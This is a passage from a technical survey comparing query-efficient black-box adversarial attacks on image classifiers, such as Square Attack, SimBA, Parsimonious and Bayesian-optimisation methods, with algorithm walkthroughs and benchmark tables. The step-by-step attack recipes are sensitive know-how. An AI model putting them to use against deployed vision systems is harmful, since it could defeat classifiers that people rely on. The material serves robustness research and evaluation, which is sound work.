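| Perlin, Bayesian | 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 |
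| Perlin, Bayesian | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 |
| Perlin, random | 1,000 | 91.6% | 36.3 |
| Perlin, L-BFGS | 100 | 71.7% | 19.8 |
| Perlin, L-BFGS | 1,000 | 86.5% | 70.1 |
| Bandits-TD | 100 | 36.7% | 29.0 |
| Bandits-TD | 1,000 | 73.6% | 224 |
| Bandits-TD | 10,000 | 96.9% | 888 |

Bayesian optimisation therefore learns something useful, at least in four dimensions, where it cuts the mean number of queries by a factor of five at the same success rate. But one typical random pattern fools more images than Bandits-TD did with 100 queries, so most of the advantage over Bandits-TD at this budget comes from using this type of pattern.

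The mean of 36.3 for random choice also makes most images look harder than they are. Co and colleagues calculated it by dividing 1,000 patterns by the number that fooled the network on each image, then averaging the results. An image counts as 2 if half the patterns work on it, but as 1,000 if only one does. A few hard images can therefore account for most of the mean, and a model of past scores can help most on those images.

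Ten times as many queries raised the success rate of Bayesian optimisation by only 1.2 percentage points. The Perlin attack adjusts only four parameters, and for some images no setting of them fools the classifier. Bandits-TD therefore overtakes it, as it does Bayes-Attack, when more queries are allowed.

The two studies report inconsistent results for Bandits-TD. Shukla and colleagues report a 66% success rate on Inception-v3 within 200 queries at a smaller bound, whereas Co and colleagues needed a limit of 1,000 queries to reach 74%. The implementations or settings must have differed, which is a reason to compare attacks only within each table.

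### Low counts with large perturbations

Zhao and colleagues also built BO-ADMM, a Bayesian version of their ZO-ADMM attack, which alternates between lowering the loss and limiting the distortion. BO-ADMM replaces the gradient estimate with a Gaussian process. The targeted tests used 200 images from each dataset, with all nine wrong classes as targets, and had no effective ℓ∞ bound.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Queries to first success | ℓ2 distortion |
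|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ZO-ADMM | 98.3% | 493.6 | 1.975 |
| MNIST | BO-ADMM | 87% | 52.1 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ZO-ADMM | 98.7% | 421 | 0.417 |
| CIFAR-10 | BO-ADMM | 84.1% | 46.3 | 5.29 |

On CIFAR-10, BO-ADMM used about a ninth as many queries as ZO-ADMM, but its perturbations were almost 13 times as long. At a length of 5.29, they changed pixel values by a root-mean-square average of about 24 brightness steps, compared with about 2 for ZO-ADMM, and were no longer subtle.

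Zhao and colleagues attribute the distortion to a lack of precise control over the perturbation. BO-ADMM's design may contribute to this. It fits its Gaussian process to the sum of the classifier's loss and a quadratic penalty, although the attacker can calculate the penalty exactly. Modelling only the loss and adding the penalty afterwards would leave the Gaussian process less to learn. BO-ADMM also searches all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image directly.

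A hybrid attack starts with Bayesian optimisation and then switches to gradient estimation to shrink the perturbation. It took 380 queries on MNIST and 320 on CIFAR-10 to reach the same ℓ2 distortion as ZO-ADMM, 23–24% fewer than ZO-ADMM needed. BO-ADMM's apparent 89% saving in queries therefore comes mostly from accepting larger perturbations.

### Paying in computation

Every query adds a row and a column to K, and the time to factorise K from scratch grows with the cube of its size. One factorisation therefore takes 125 times as long after 1,000 queries as after 200.

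Fitting the kernel multiplies this computation. After every five queries, Ru and colleagues search for new settings by trying a grid of 5,000 combinations and refining the best five. Each combination needs its own factorisation, which takes about n³/3 operations, so the grid search alone takes about 13 billion operations at 200 queries and 1.7 trillion at 1,000. The attacker also has to maximise the acquisition function before each query.

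If the kernel settings stay the same, the attacker can reduce the work by extending the previous factorisation, which takes computation proportional to n². Co and colleagues reduce it by using a sparse Gaussian process, which approximates the full model.

Ru and colleagues recommend their attack when the money, computation or risk of detection involved in evaluating the target far outweighs the burden of running the attack. Price alone is a weak reason, because Bayes-Attack saved an average of 62 queries per success over Parsimonious, worth about nine cents at the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Google charged in 2019. Query limits and the risk of detection are better reasons. Bayes-Attack's success rate falls behind when the budget exceeds 1,000 queries, so the attacker has little reason to continue into the range where the computation is heaviest.

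### Using a substitute model as the starting guess

The methods described so far start with no information about which perturbations will work. An attacker with a substitute model can use fewer queries, because an image that fools one network often fools another. Cheng and colleagues use this in an attack called P-BO, which incorporates the substitute model into the Gaussian process.

Let f be the attack score on the target and f′ the same score on the substitute, which the attacker can evaluate for free. P-BO uses λf′ as the mean that the Gaussian process assumes before any queries. The prediction becomes

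μ(δ) = λf′(δ) + aᵀK⁻¹(y − λy′),

where y′ lists the substitute's scores for the past queries. The Gaussian process thus only has to learn the difference between the target and λ times the substitute. The formula for σ² stays the same.

The weight λ is there because a poor substitute can do harm. Cheng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total shortfall from the best possible score, and with λ = 1 it is proportional to the size of f − f′. For an unrelated substitute, this difference is usually larger than f itself. Two linear functions of equal size, for example, have to point within 60 degrees of each other for subtraction to help, and random ones in a high-dimensional space almost never do. P-BO therefore chooses the λ under which the observed scores are most likely. For a fixed kernel, this is

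λ = y′ᵀK⁻¹y / y′ᵀK⁻¹y′.

The ImageNet test used 1,000 images, untargeted attacks under an ℓ∞ bound and a budget of 1,000 queries, the first ten of them random. The substitute model was ResNet-152. Each cell again gives the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, no substitute | 89.2%; 169 / 105 | 97.8%; 133 / 85 | 77.5%; 219 / 140 |
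| Full image, P-BO, λ = 1 | 60.8%; 186 / 75 | 78.7%; 136 / 26 | 43.9%; 223 / 115 |
| Full image, P-BO, fitted λ | 91.4%; 115 / 58 | 98.7%; 95 / 54 | 83.6%; 189 / 93 |
| Reduced space, no substitute | 94.1%; 104 / 58 | 98.2%; 102 / 61 | 86.7%; 170 / 116 |
| Reduced space, P-BO, λ = 1 | 85.4%; 182 / 90 | 86.8%; 193 / 56 | 67.5%; 236 / 240 |
| Reduced space, P-BO, fitted λ | 94.4%; 81 / 45 | 98.8%; 94 / 60 | 88.2%; 148 / 81 |

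Relying fully on the substitute made the attack worse on all three networks. Giving the substitute a fitted weight reduced the mean number of queries in the reduced space by between 8% and 22% and slightly raised the success rate. On Inception-v3, reducing the search space alone cut queries by 38%, using the substitute alone cut them by 32%, and doing both cut them by 52%.

These reductions are useful, but P-BO doesn't need the fewest queries on every image. It uses ten queries before it proposes anything, while Square Attack, a random search without a substitute model, had a median of 17 queries and a success rate of 97.8% on MobileNet-v2.

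On CIFAR-10, P-BO needed a median of 11 queries on each of the three undefended networks, again the lowest possible count. The weight λ starts at 1, so the first proposed perturbation relies heavily on the substitute, and at least half of the successful attacks were in effect transfer attacks that followed ten random queries. By the fifth round, the fitted λ was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 but 0.4 on ImageNet, where the networks evidently resemble each other less.

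Cheng and colleagues also tested the substitute, ResNet-152, alone. They ignored the target's scores and kept trying perturbations that scored well on the substitute until one worked. This fooled Inception-v3 on 39.8% of images with a median of two queries. Learning from the target's scores raised the success rate to 94.4%, so the Gaussian process matters most for images where transfer fails.

The choice of substitute model made little difference once the attack fitted λ. With ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 or a Swin Transformer in place of ResNet-152, the attack averaged between 90 and 92 queries on Inception-v3, with success rates of 95–98%.

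### Work from 2026

*GRAPE* uses the Gaussian process from Bayesian optimisation to estimate gradients. A Gaussian process model of a smooth function also gives a normal distribution for the function's gradient, so Suwandi and Yin can use past scores to estimate the gradient without measuring it directly. They first choose queries that reduce uncertainty about the gradient at the current point, then choose a direction and move.

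An earlier method picks the direction most likely to lower the function. Suwandi and Yin object that a tiny decrease can be as likely as a large one. For example, a slope with mean −2 and standard deviation 1 has a 97.7% chance of being negative, and so does a slope with mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Suwandi and Yin instead rank directions by the expected decrease given that the function goes down, which is about 2.05 for the first slope and 0.21 for the second.

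This rule has its own weakness, because it ignores what happens when the function goes up. A slope with mean +1 and deviation 3 is more likely to go up than down, but it scores 2.06, slightly above the steep and nearly certain descent. Multiplying by the chance of descent, as expected improvement does, would reduce its score to 0.76 and that of the steep descent to 2.01. Suwandi and Yin acknowledge that an uncertain gradient can distort the ranking, so they first use queries to reduce the uncertainty. They report an average speedup of 5.4 times in black-box attacks, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rather than ImageNet.

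*ATLAS-AL* (2026) describes Ru and colleagues' attack as the closest known method to its own. But *ATLAS-AL* uses queries to learn a model of the whole set of adversarial examples for a target system, and it chooses those queries to reduce the model's errors rather than to raise the attack score. An attacker who needs only one wrong label would have little use for most of the information this gathers.

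## Random search and combinatorial search

Square Attack, the random search that had a lower median query count than P-BO on MobileNet-v2, does not use rejected changes to choose later ones. Three slightly older attacks, SimBA, Parsimonious and SignHunter, also build up a perturbation by testing changes directly, and they differ mainly in which changes they try. Square Attack has since become the usual baseline. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses only Square Attack to generate its adversarial examples, citing the attack's top rank in BlackboxBench.

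### SimBA

SimBA, by Guo and colleagues, can be written in fewer than 20 lines of code. The attacker starts with a list of perpendicular directions of length 1 and draws one, q, at random. The first query tests the current image plus 0.2q. If the probability of the true class falls, the attacker keeps the step. Otherwise the attacker tests the current image minus 0.2q, and if that doesn't lower the probability either, discards q and draws another direction.

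Each query tests a candidate step directly, unlike in ZOO. The attacker makes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction on average, because it tries the second sign only when the first fails.

The directions can be single pixel values or the low-frequency waves of the discrete cosine transform. On ResNet-50, adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true class's probability for 98% of the waves but only 73% of the pixel values, so the pixel version wastes more queries.

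Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images on ResNet-50, with no fixed limit on perturbation size. They allowed up to 10,000 directions per image (at most 20,000 queries) for untargeted attacks and 30,000 (at most 60,000 queries) for targeted ones.

| Goal | Directions | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Pixel values | 98.6% | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 |
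| Untargeted | Waves | 97.8% | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 |
| Targeted | Pixel values | 100% | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 |
| Targeted | Waves | 96.5% | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 |

In targeted attacks, the waves lower the median but raise the mean. They work faster on most images and much more slowly, or not at all, on a few. (The text of the paper gives the untargeted mean for waves as 1,232 rather than 1,283.)

Because the steps are at right angles to each other, the perturbation's length after T accepted steps is 0.2·√T, or slightly less if some pixel values reach their minimum or maximum. A length limit of 5 therefore allows (5/0.2)² = 625 accepted steps, which take about 900 queries when nearly every direction helps. After that, progress stalls because the attacker can't reverse an early step to make room for a better one. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) observed this plateau in *Square Attack*.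 With a limit of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries, SimBA with waves failed on 35.5% of images on Inception-v3.

### Why the corners are good places to look

An ℓ∞ bound limits perturbations to a box with one dimension per pixel value. At a corner of the box, every value changes by +ε or −ε. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) argue that an attacker can search the corners alone.

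Their argument treats the loss as roughly linear across the box. A perturbation δ then raises it by

Σ gᵢδᵢ,

where gᵢ is the slope for pixel value i. Each term depends on only one pixel value and is largest at δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), so the best perturbation is a corner. Suppose three pixel values have slopes of 4, 1 and −2, and ε = 0.05. The corner (0.05, 0.05, −0.05) raises the loss by 0.35. A perturbation in the exact direction of the gradient, scaled to fit the box, is (0.05, 0.0125, −0.025), and it raises the loss by only 0.26. The attacker also needs just the sign of each slope and has no step length to tune.

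Real losses aren't linear, so Moon and colleagues ran a white-box gradient attack to convergence and examined the final perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 network, most of its values were at +ε or −ε, although any value in between was allowed. Results on ImageNet were similar.

That CIFAR-10 network was adversarially trained, so good corners exist for defended models too. But a mediocre corner is often enough to fool an undefended model, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found with their partly random signs. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated that test with correct signs for the 30% of pixel values with the largest gradients and fooled undefended networks on about 70% of images.

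### Parsimonious

Moon and colleagues divide a 256 × 256 perturbation into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, separately for each colour channel, and enlarge it to the size of the image. This gives 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks. All of them start at −ε, and the attacker looks for the set of blocks to switch to +ε:

1. Take 64 blocks and measure how much switching each one would raise the loss, at one query per block.
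2. Switch the block with the largest gain, then the next, until no remaining switch helps.
3. Test whether switching any of these blocks back would now raise the loss.
4. Repeat for the other blocks, then split every block into four and start again.

Every switch changes the gains of the other blocks, and remeasuring them all would take too many queries, so the attacker remeasures only the block at the top of the list. Suppose blocks A, B and C have gains of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. After switching A, the attacker remeasures B and gets 0.22. This is still above C's old gain of 0.10, so the attacker switches B without remeasuring C.

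The shortcut is safe if gains can only shrink as more blocks switch, a property called submodularity. Neural networks aren't guaranteed to have this property. In a two-value example from the paper, switching the second value raises the loss by 0.57 if the first is at −ε but by 1.43 if the first is at +ε. The attacker may then overlook a block whose gain has grown, which uses extra queries but can't lower the loss already reached.

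The untargeted test used 10,000 correctly classified images on Inception-v3, with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Parsimonious succeeded on 98.5%, with a mean of 722 queries and a median of 237. For targeted attacks on 1,000 images with random targets and a budget of 100,000 queries, it succeeded on 99.9%, with a mean of 7,485 queries and a median of 5,373.

Measuring all 192 blocks once takes 192 queries, so the median untargeted attack probably ended before the attacker had finished with the coarsest blocks. The attacker measures a batch of 64 switches before combining any, which also explains why the median was 73 or 74 in Shukla and colleagues' test with 200 queries.

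### SignHunter

SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, needs no list of gains. The attacker starts with an arbitrary corner and flips the sign of every value at once, then the first half of the values, the second half, each quarter, and so on. Each flip takes one query, and the attacker keeps it unless the loss falls. Going down to single values would take more than half a million queries on Inception-v3, but most attacks succeed long before that.

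Untargeted SignHunter failed on 2% of 1,000 ImageNet images and took a mean of 579 queries against Inception-v3, with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. It has no settings to tune, but its regions follow the order in which the computer stores the pixel values, so in practice they are horizontal bands, whatever the picture shows.

### Square Attack step by step

Square Attack drops the fixed order and the fixed grid. In its ℓ∞ version, the attacker proceeds as follows:

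1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe changes each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random. Query the result.
2. Choose a square patch at a random position. For each colour channel, pick +ε or −ε at random and set the perturbation to that value throughout the patch.
3. Query the result. If the classifier is fooled, stop. If the score has improved, keep the patch; otherwise restore what was there before.
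4. Return to step 2, making the patches smaller according to a fixed schedule.

Each patch replaces the old perturbation rather than adding to it, so the perturbation stays at a corner of the L∞ ball, except where that would push a pixel value out of the valid range. There are eight patch colours, one for each combination of signs in the three channels.

For untargeted attacks, a square patch initially covers 5% of the image, and this share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. On Inception-v3, the patch's side shrinks from 67 pixels to 47, then 33, and eventually 4. After the early patches make coarse changes, later ones refine a perturbation that already works fairly well.

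Take a greyscale image of 4 × 4 pixels and let + and − stand for changes of +ε and −ε. The score is the margin M, which must rise above zero. Suppose the first three queries go like this:

| Query | Perturbation tested | M | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stripes: every row is + − − + | −1.20 | Starting point |
| 2 | Set rows 1–2, columns 2–3 to + | −0.85 | Keep |
| 3 | Also set rows 3–4, columns 3–4 to − | −0.97 | Reject |

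After the second query, the top two rows are + + + + and the bottom two are still + − − +. The third perturbation scores better than the stripes, but the attacker rejects it because it doesn't improve on the best score so far, −0.85. The attacker then applies the next patch to the perturbation from query 2.

SimBA would now test the opposite sign, but this makes less sense at a corner, where each value has only one other setting. In query 3, column 3 was already at −, so the patch only changed column 4 from + to −. A + patch in the same place would leave column 4 alone and change column 3 instead. If the loss is roughly linear, a rejected patch means that the values it would have changed are, taken together, already on the better side.

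### Square Attack's query counts

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. They also ran SignHunter's published code. Their VGG-16 used batch normalisation. Each cell gives the success rate on correctly classified images, then the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

| Network | Square Attack | SignHunter |
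|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.7%; 197 / 24 | 99.0%; 471 / 95 |
| ResNet-50 | 100%; 73 / 11 | 99.9%; 129 / 39 |
| VGG-16 | 100%; 31 / 1 | 99.7%; 95 / 43 |

A median of 1 query on VGG-16 means the starting stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images. Even on Inception-v3, half of the successful attacks ended while the patches were still at least 47 pixels wide. Chance affects individual images but has little effect on the overall result. Ten runs on ResNet-50 with different random seeds gave a mean of 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2.

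For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues use the negative log probability of the target class as the loss instead of the margin M. They found that using M took more queries, perhaps because the strongest rival class keeps changing, so patches chosen against one rival undo progress against another. The first patches are also smaller, covering 1% of the image.

The targeted test used 1,000 images on Inception-v3 with random targets, the same ε and a budget of 100,000 queries. Every attack succeeded, with a mean of 4,584 queries and a median of 2,859. The mean is 23 times that of the untargeted test and the median about 119 times, because few random patterns produce one particular class out of 1,000.

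### The effect of shape, colour and starting pattern

An ablation on ResNet-50 tested how much each choice contributes, using untargeted attacks on 1,000 images with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Every version succeeded on every image.

| Pixels changed | Signs | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Random pixels | 393 | 132 |
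| Scattered | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random pixels | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Random squares | 90 | 20 |
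| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The patches matter most for the mean number of queries. Gathering the changed pixels into a square cuts it from 401 to 153, and giving the square a single colour cuts it further to 73. The stripes mainly help the median, because they fool the classifier on easy images immediately but do little for hard ones. With scattered pixels, they cut the median from 132 to 48 and leave the mean almost unchanged.

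The attack in the top row uses no patches, stripes or uniform colours, yet it fooled ResNet-50 on every image with a mean of 393 queries. Any attack's low query count on this network at ε = 0.05 is therefore partly due to how easy the network is to fool.

Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the use of squares by how convolutional networks process images. The first layer applies small square filters, and a patch can change a filter's output most when it covers the filter's whole window. For a given number of pixels, a square contains the largest number of complete windows. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle 14 and a 3 × 12 rectangle 10. This agrees with the small advantage of squares over rectangles.

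The uniform colour helps because the loss tends to have similar slopes at neighbouring pixels. If all the slopes in an h × h patch were equal, a uniform change would move the loss in proportion to h², while changes with random signs would mostly cancel and move it in proportion to h. The actual saving is much smaller, a factor of about two, because the slopes within a patch are only partly alike.

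Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search converges for squares with independent signs, but the proof fails for uniform patches because some patterns of slopes cancel out inside every patch. The pattern in their proof, (−1)^(kl) for row k and column l, doesn't cancel in a 2 × 2 patch, but a checkerboard, (−1)^(k+l), does. The version with independent signs took twice as many queries on average, so the missing proof is not a reason to avoid uniform patches.

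### Where random search loses its advantage

Random search benefits from the many patterns that fool an undefended network, and its lead over combinatorial search shrinks when such patterns are rare, as in targeted attacks. By each paper's own figures, Parsimonious needs on average 3.7 times as many queries as Square Attack in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, but only 1.6 times as many in targeted ones.

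A tighter bound has a similar effect. At ε = 4/255, or about 0.016, Square Attack's median query count rises from 1 to 115 on VGG-16 and from 24 to 391 on Inception-v3, where it fails on 5.4% of images. The initial stripes alone fool fewer images, so the attacker has to accumulate many small improvements.

The corner argument doesn't carry over to an ℓ2 bound, which has no corners. If an attack changes every value by the same amount, an ℓ2 limit of 5 on Inception-v3 allows a change of only 0.0097 per value, about 2.5 brightness steps. SignHunter, which works this way, failed on 23% of images under that limit, compared with 11% for Bandits-TD in the same test.

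The ℓ2 version of Square Attack makes more concentrated changes by removing the perturbation from one square window and using the freed ℓ2 norm to strengthen the perturbation in another. With an ℓ2 limit of 5, untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 failed on 7.1% of images and took a mean of 1,100 queries and a median of 385. In targeted attacks on 200 images with a limit of 60,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 33.5%, compared with 24.5% for Bandits-TD and 25.5% for SimBA with waves. Its successful attacks had the lowest mean, 19,794 queries, but the three methods succeeded on different sets of images, so their means are not directly comparable.

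Searching the corners of the allowed perturbation range is also a poor fit for an attacker who wants the smallest possible perturbation, because Square Attack uses the full allowed perturbation from its first query and stops at the first success. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), Square Attack succeeded on all 100 ImageNet images, while a method that estimates gradients of a smoothed loss succeeded on fewer but with much smaller perturbations.

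### Attempts to improve on Square Attack

*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaces the squares with superpixels, which are compact groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It flips the sign of the perturbation in one superpixel and one colour channel at a time. After trying every superpixel, it divides the image about four times as finely.

The Superpixel Attack paper tested 19 networks, one of them an undefended ResNet-50, on 5,000 images with ε = 4/255. On the ResNet-50, Superpixel Attack left 87.28% of images misclassified after 1,000 queries, compared with 84.64% for Square Attack. After 100 queries it had no advantage, reaching 47.52% compared with 47.56% for Square Attack and 50.08% for SignHunter. These rates include images that the network misclassified before the attack. Following the image's outlines seems to help on images that are still classified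 correctly after the first few hundred queries, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only one undefended network.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents RIBA, an attack that uses past scores to choose better proposals. RIBA draws perturbations from a normal distribution over a 32 × 32 × 3 grid. A neural network with one hidden layer of six units learns to predict the score M from the perturbations queried so far. After each query, the attacker updates this network 40 times, then updates the distribution 120 times to shift it towards higher predicted scores. None of these updates requires querying the target. RIBA resembles Bayesian optimisation with a neural network in place of the Gaussian process.

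On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with ε = 8/255, RIBA needed a mean of 107 queries and a median of 50, compared with 147 and 67 for Square Attack, and both attacks succeeded on every image. The ImageNet test used 1,000 correctly classified images, ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. RIBA's median was 22.5% lower than Square Attack's on ViT-B/16, a transformer, but its mean on Inception-v3 was higher than Square Attack's 221. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose striped starting patterns for Square Attack because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to stripes, so RIBA's advantage on ViT-B/16 may come from Square Attack having a weaker start on transformers. Running Square Attack on ViT-B/16 with several starting patterns would test this.

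## Published comparisons of the families on one ImageNet model

Two papers compared targeted attacks from different families on Inception-v3, with random target classes. Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with gradient estimation, and Ru and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with both. In a third paper, Zhao and colleagues compared several gradient estimators under the same conditions. All three groups found that their own attack needed the fewest queries.

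### GenAttack against gradient estimation

Alzantot and colleagues report the median number of queries and the size of the perturbation, both at the first success:

| Attack | Median queries | ℓ2 distortion per pixel | Largest change to a pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 11,081 | 0.00023 | 0.05 |
| AutoZOOM | 13,099 | 0.00081 | 0.75 |
| NES | 14,737 | 0.00019 | 0.05 |

GenAttack needed 15% fewer queries than AutoZOOM, but the two attacks were not under the same limit on how much they could change the image. AutoZOOM penalises the ℓ2 distortion but does not limit the change to any single pixel value. Its largest change was 0.75, or 191 of the 255 brightness steps, which is 15 times the 0.05 bound on GenAttack and NES. Within that bound, AutoZOOM would probably have needed more than 13,099 queries. The 15% difference is also not evidence of which attack needs fewer queries at a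 given ℓ2 distortion, because GenAttack is not designed to keep that distortion low.

The ℓ2 column may give each perturbation's squared length divided by 268,203, the number of pixel values in an image. It can't give the length divided by that number, because a perturbation inside the 0.05 bound has a length of at most 25.9, or 0.000097 per pixel value, and GenAttack's figure is 0.00023. If the figures are squared lengths per pixel value, the perturbations have typical lengths of 7.9 for GenAttack, 14.7 for AutoZOOM and 7.1 for NES. AutoZOOM's perturbations would then be more than twice as long as in the original test by Tu and colleagues, where the same conversion gives about 6.

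GenAttack's lead over AutoZOOM also depends on how queries are counted. If the elite, one query in six, were counted in every generation, GenAttack's median would be 13,296, slightly more than AutoZOOM's. Leaving out the elite is legitimate, but the lead isn't large.

GenAttack and NES worked under the same bound, so their 25% gap is easier to interpret. However, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries in their own test of NES, and GenAttack's count is only 4% lower than that.

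Chance could explain much of the difference between the two NES medians. In the 2017 version of the NES paper, the mean is 24,780 queries, about twice the median. If the counts follow a lognormal distribution with that much skew, the median over 100 images has a standard error of about 15%. If Alzantot and colleagues ran NES on the same 100 images they used for GenAttack, their median is less than two standard errors above the original.

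The GenAttack paper also reports results for ZOO, which succeeded on 18% of the images with a median of 2,611,456 queries, 236 times GenAttack's median (the paper says 237). The medians cover only successful attacks, 18 for ZOO and 100 for GenAttack, so if anything the ratio understates the difference. The budget of a million queries can't have applied to ZOO, since half of its successes took more than 2.6 million. ZOO can have fooled the network on at most nine images within a million queries.

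### Bayesian optimisation with 2,000 queries

Ru and colleagues used 50 correctly classified images with one random target each, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and a budget of 2,000 queries. They tested their Bayesian attack with the additive model, with a learned grid size d′ and with a standard Gaussian process.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published success rates and means. The first counts each failure as 2,000 queries, and the second divides the total number of queries by the number of successes.

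| Attack | Images fooled | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, failures as 2,000 | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, additive | 30 | 60% | 1,206 | 1,524 | 2,540 |
| Bayesian, learned d′ | 16 | 32% | 938 | 1,660 | 5,190 |
| Bayesian, standard | 8 | 16% | 1,232 | 1,877 | 11,700 |
| GenAttack | 6 | 12% | 1,266 | 1,912 | 15,900 |
| AutoZOOM | 1 | 2% | 1,451 | 1,989 | 99,500 |
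| ZOO | 0 | 0% | – | 2,000 | – |

Judged by successes only, the version that learns d′ is the most efficient, with 22% fewer queries than the additive one. But it fooled the network on 14 fewer images, and counting failures as 2,000 queries reverses the order:

- additive: 0.60 × 1,206 + 0.40 × 2,000 = 1,524
- learned d′: 0.32 × 938 + 0.68 × 2,000 = 1,660

This correction still understates the queries needed by attacks that often fail, because nobody knows how many more queries the failures would have taken. It also gives the weaker attacks similar figures, all just below 2,000. The number of queries per success shows the differences between them more clearly, and is more useful to an attacker who has many images and doesn't mind which of them works.

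Ru and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test has more data, with 450 attacks and a budget of 1,000 queries each, but leaving failures out of the averages distorts them more there. AutoZOOM had the lowest mean, 154 queries, but succeeded only 38% of the time. The additive Bayesian attack had a mean of 222 queries and succeeded 87% of the time. Counting each failure as 1,000 queries raises AutoZOOM's mean to 679 and the additive attack's to 323.

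The ImageNet comparison used only 50 images, so its success rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 46% to 72% for the additive version and 21% to 46% for the version that learns d′. The additive version's lead is probably real, but GenAttack and the standard Bayesian attack differ by only two images, too few to rank them.

The budget of 2,000 queries also all but rules out some attacks. ZOO makes 256 queries per step, so it can complete only seven steps. AutoZOOM can take 1,000 steps, but it first raises the weight on fooling the classifier after 1,000 steps without success, just as the budget runs out. Their failure shows that they are unsuitable for such small budgets, and neither paper claimed otherwise.

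### Success against queries

Plotting success rate against the number of queries avoids having to choose an average. The curve shows S(q), the share of all attacked images on which the attack has succeeded within q queries. For n images, it rises by 1/n at the query count of each successful attack. Failed attacks never raise the curve but still count in n, so the result can't improve by leaving them out.

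Suppose an attack on five images succeeds after 400, 900 and 1,500 queries and fails on the other two within a budget of 2,000. The success-rate curve rises to 20% at 400, 40% at 900 and 60% at 1,500, then stays flat. It crosses 50% at 1,500, the median over all five images, while the median over the successes alone is 900.

The mean with failures counted at the budget B is the area above the curve,

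∫₀ᴮ [1 − S(q)] dq.

In the example, this is 400 × 1 + 500 × 0.8 + 600 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.4 = 1,360, compared with a mean of 933 for the successes only.

The area depends on the query budget B, since a larger B adds more of the region above the curve. The mean over successful attacks also depends on the budget. In the Perlin noise experiment, Bandits-TD's mean rose from 29 to 888 queries as the limit went from 100 to 10,000, although the attack stayed the same. The median over all images doesn't depend on the budget, provided that more than half of the attacks succeed.

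In Ru and colleagues' ImageNet table, the additive attack's successes had a median of 1,247 queries, so by then it had succeeded on about 15 of the 50 images, or 30%. The version that learns d′ reached 32% only with its slowest success, at 1,999 queries. It took about 750 queries longer to reach nearly the same success rate, despite its lower average query count.

Ru and colleagues let the other attacks run past 2,000 queries to find out when they would match the additive version's 60%:

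| Attack | Queries to reach 60% success | Relative to additive |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, additive | 1,985 | 1 |
| GenAttack | 4,711 | 2.4 |
| AutoZOOM | 19,451 | 9.8 |

Comparing attacks at the same success rate is much better than comparing means over different sets of images, but each count is simply the query at which the attack succeeded on its thirtieth image. Ru and colleagues chose the 60% level because their own attack reached it at the end of its run. The Bayesian curves stop there, so they can't show whether the additive attack would fool the network on the remaining 20 images or its success rate would level off, as that of Bayes-Attack did in untargeted attacks with larger budgets.

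AutoZOOM's figure of 19,451 is the least certain of the three. AutoZOOM has no ℓ∞ bound, so Ru and colleagues had to decide which of its results to accept, and they describe their rule inconsistently. In the main text, they accept a result only if the final perturbation is within the 0.05 bound. In a footnote, they say AutoZOOM can still exceed the bound at some pixels, which that rule would exclude. When they later discuss the curves, they refer to limiting the *mean* ℓ∞ norm, which would let individual perturbations exceed the bound.

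Under the strict rule, the count of 19,451 is biased upward because it includes queries that AutoZOOM spent shrinking perturbations that already fooled the network. The looser rule biases the count downward, since it allowed AutoZOOM larger perturbations than the other attacks. Clipping the perturbation to the bound during the search, as NES does, would have avoided the problem. The count also conflicts with the limit of 14,000 queries that Ru and colleagues give for competing attacks on ImageNet.

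### ZO-ADMM, NES and AutoZOOM

Zhao and colleagues ran 900 attacks, using nine random targets for each of 100 correctly classified images. ZO-ADMM succeeded in 97% of the attacks and took 16,058 queries to the first success, while NES succeeded in 98% and took 34,128. ZOO succeeded in 78% and took about 2.11 million.

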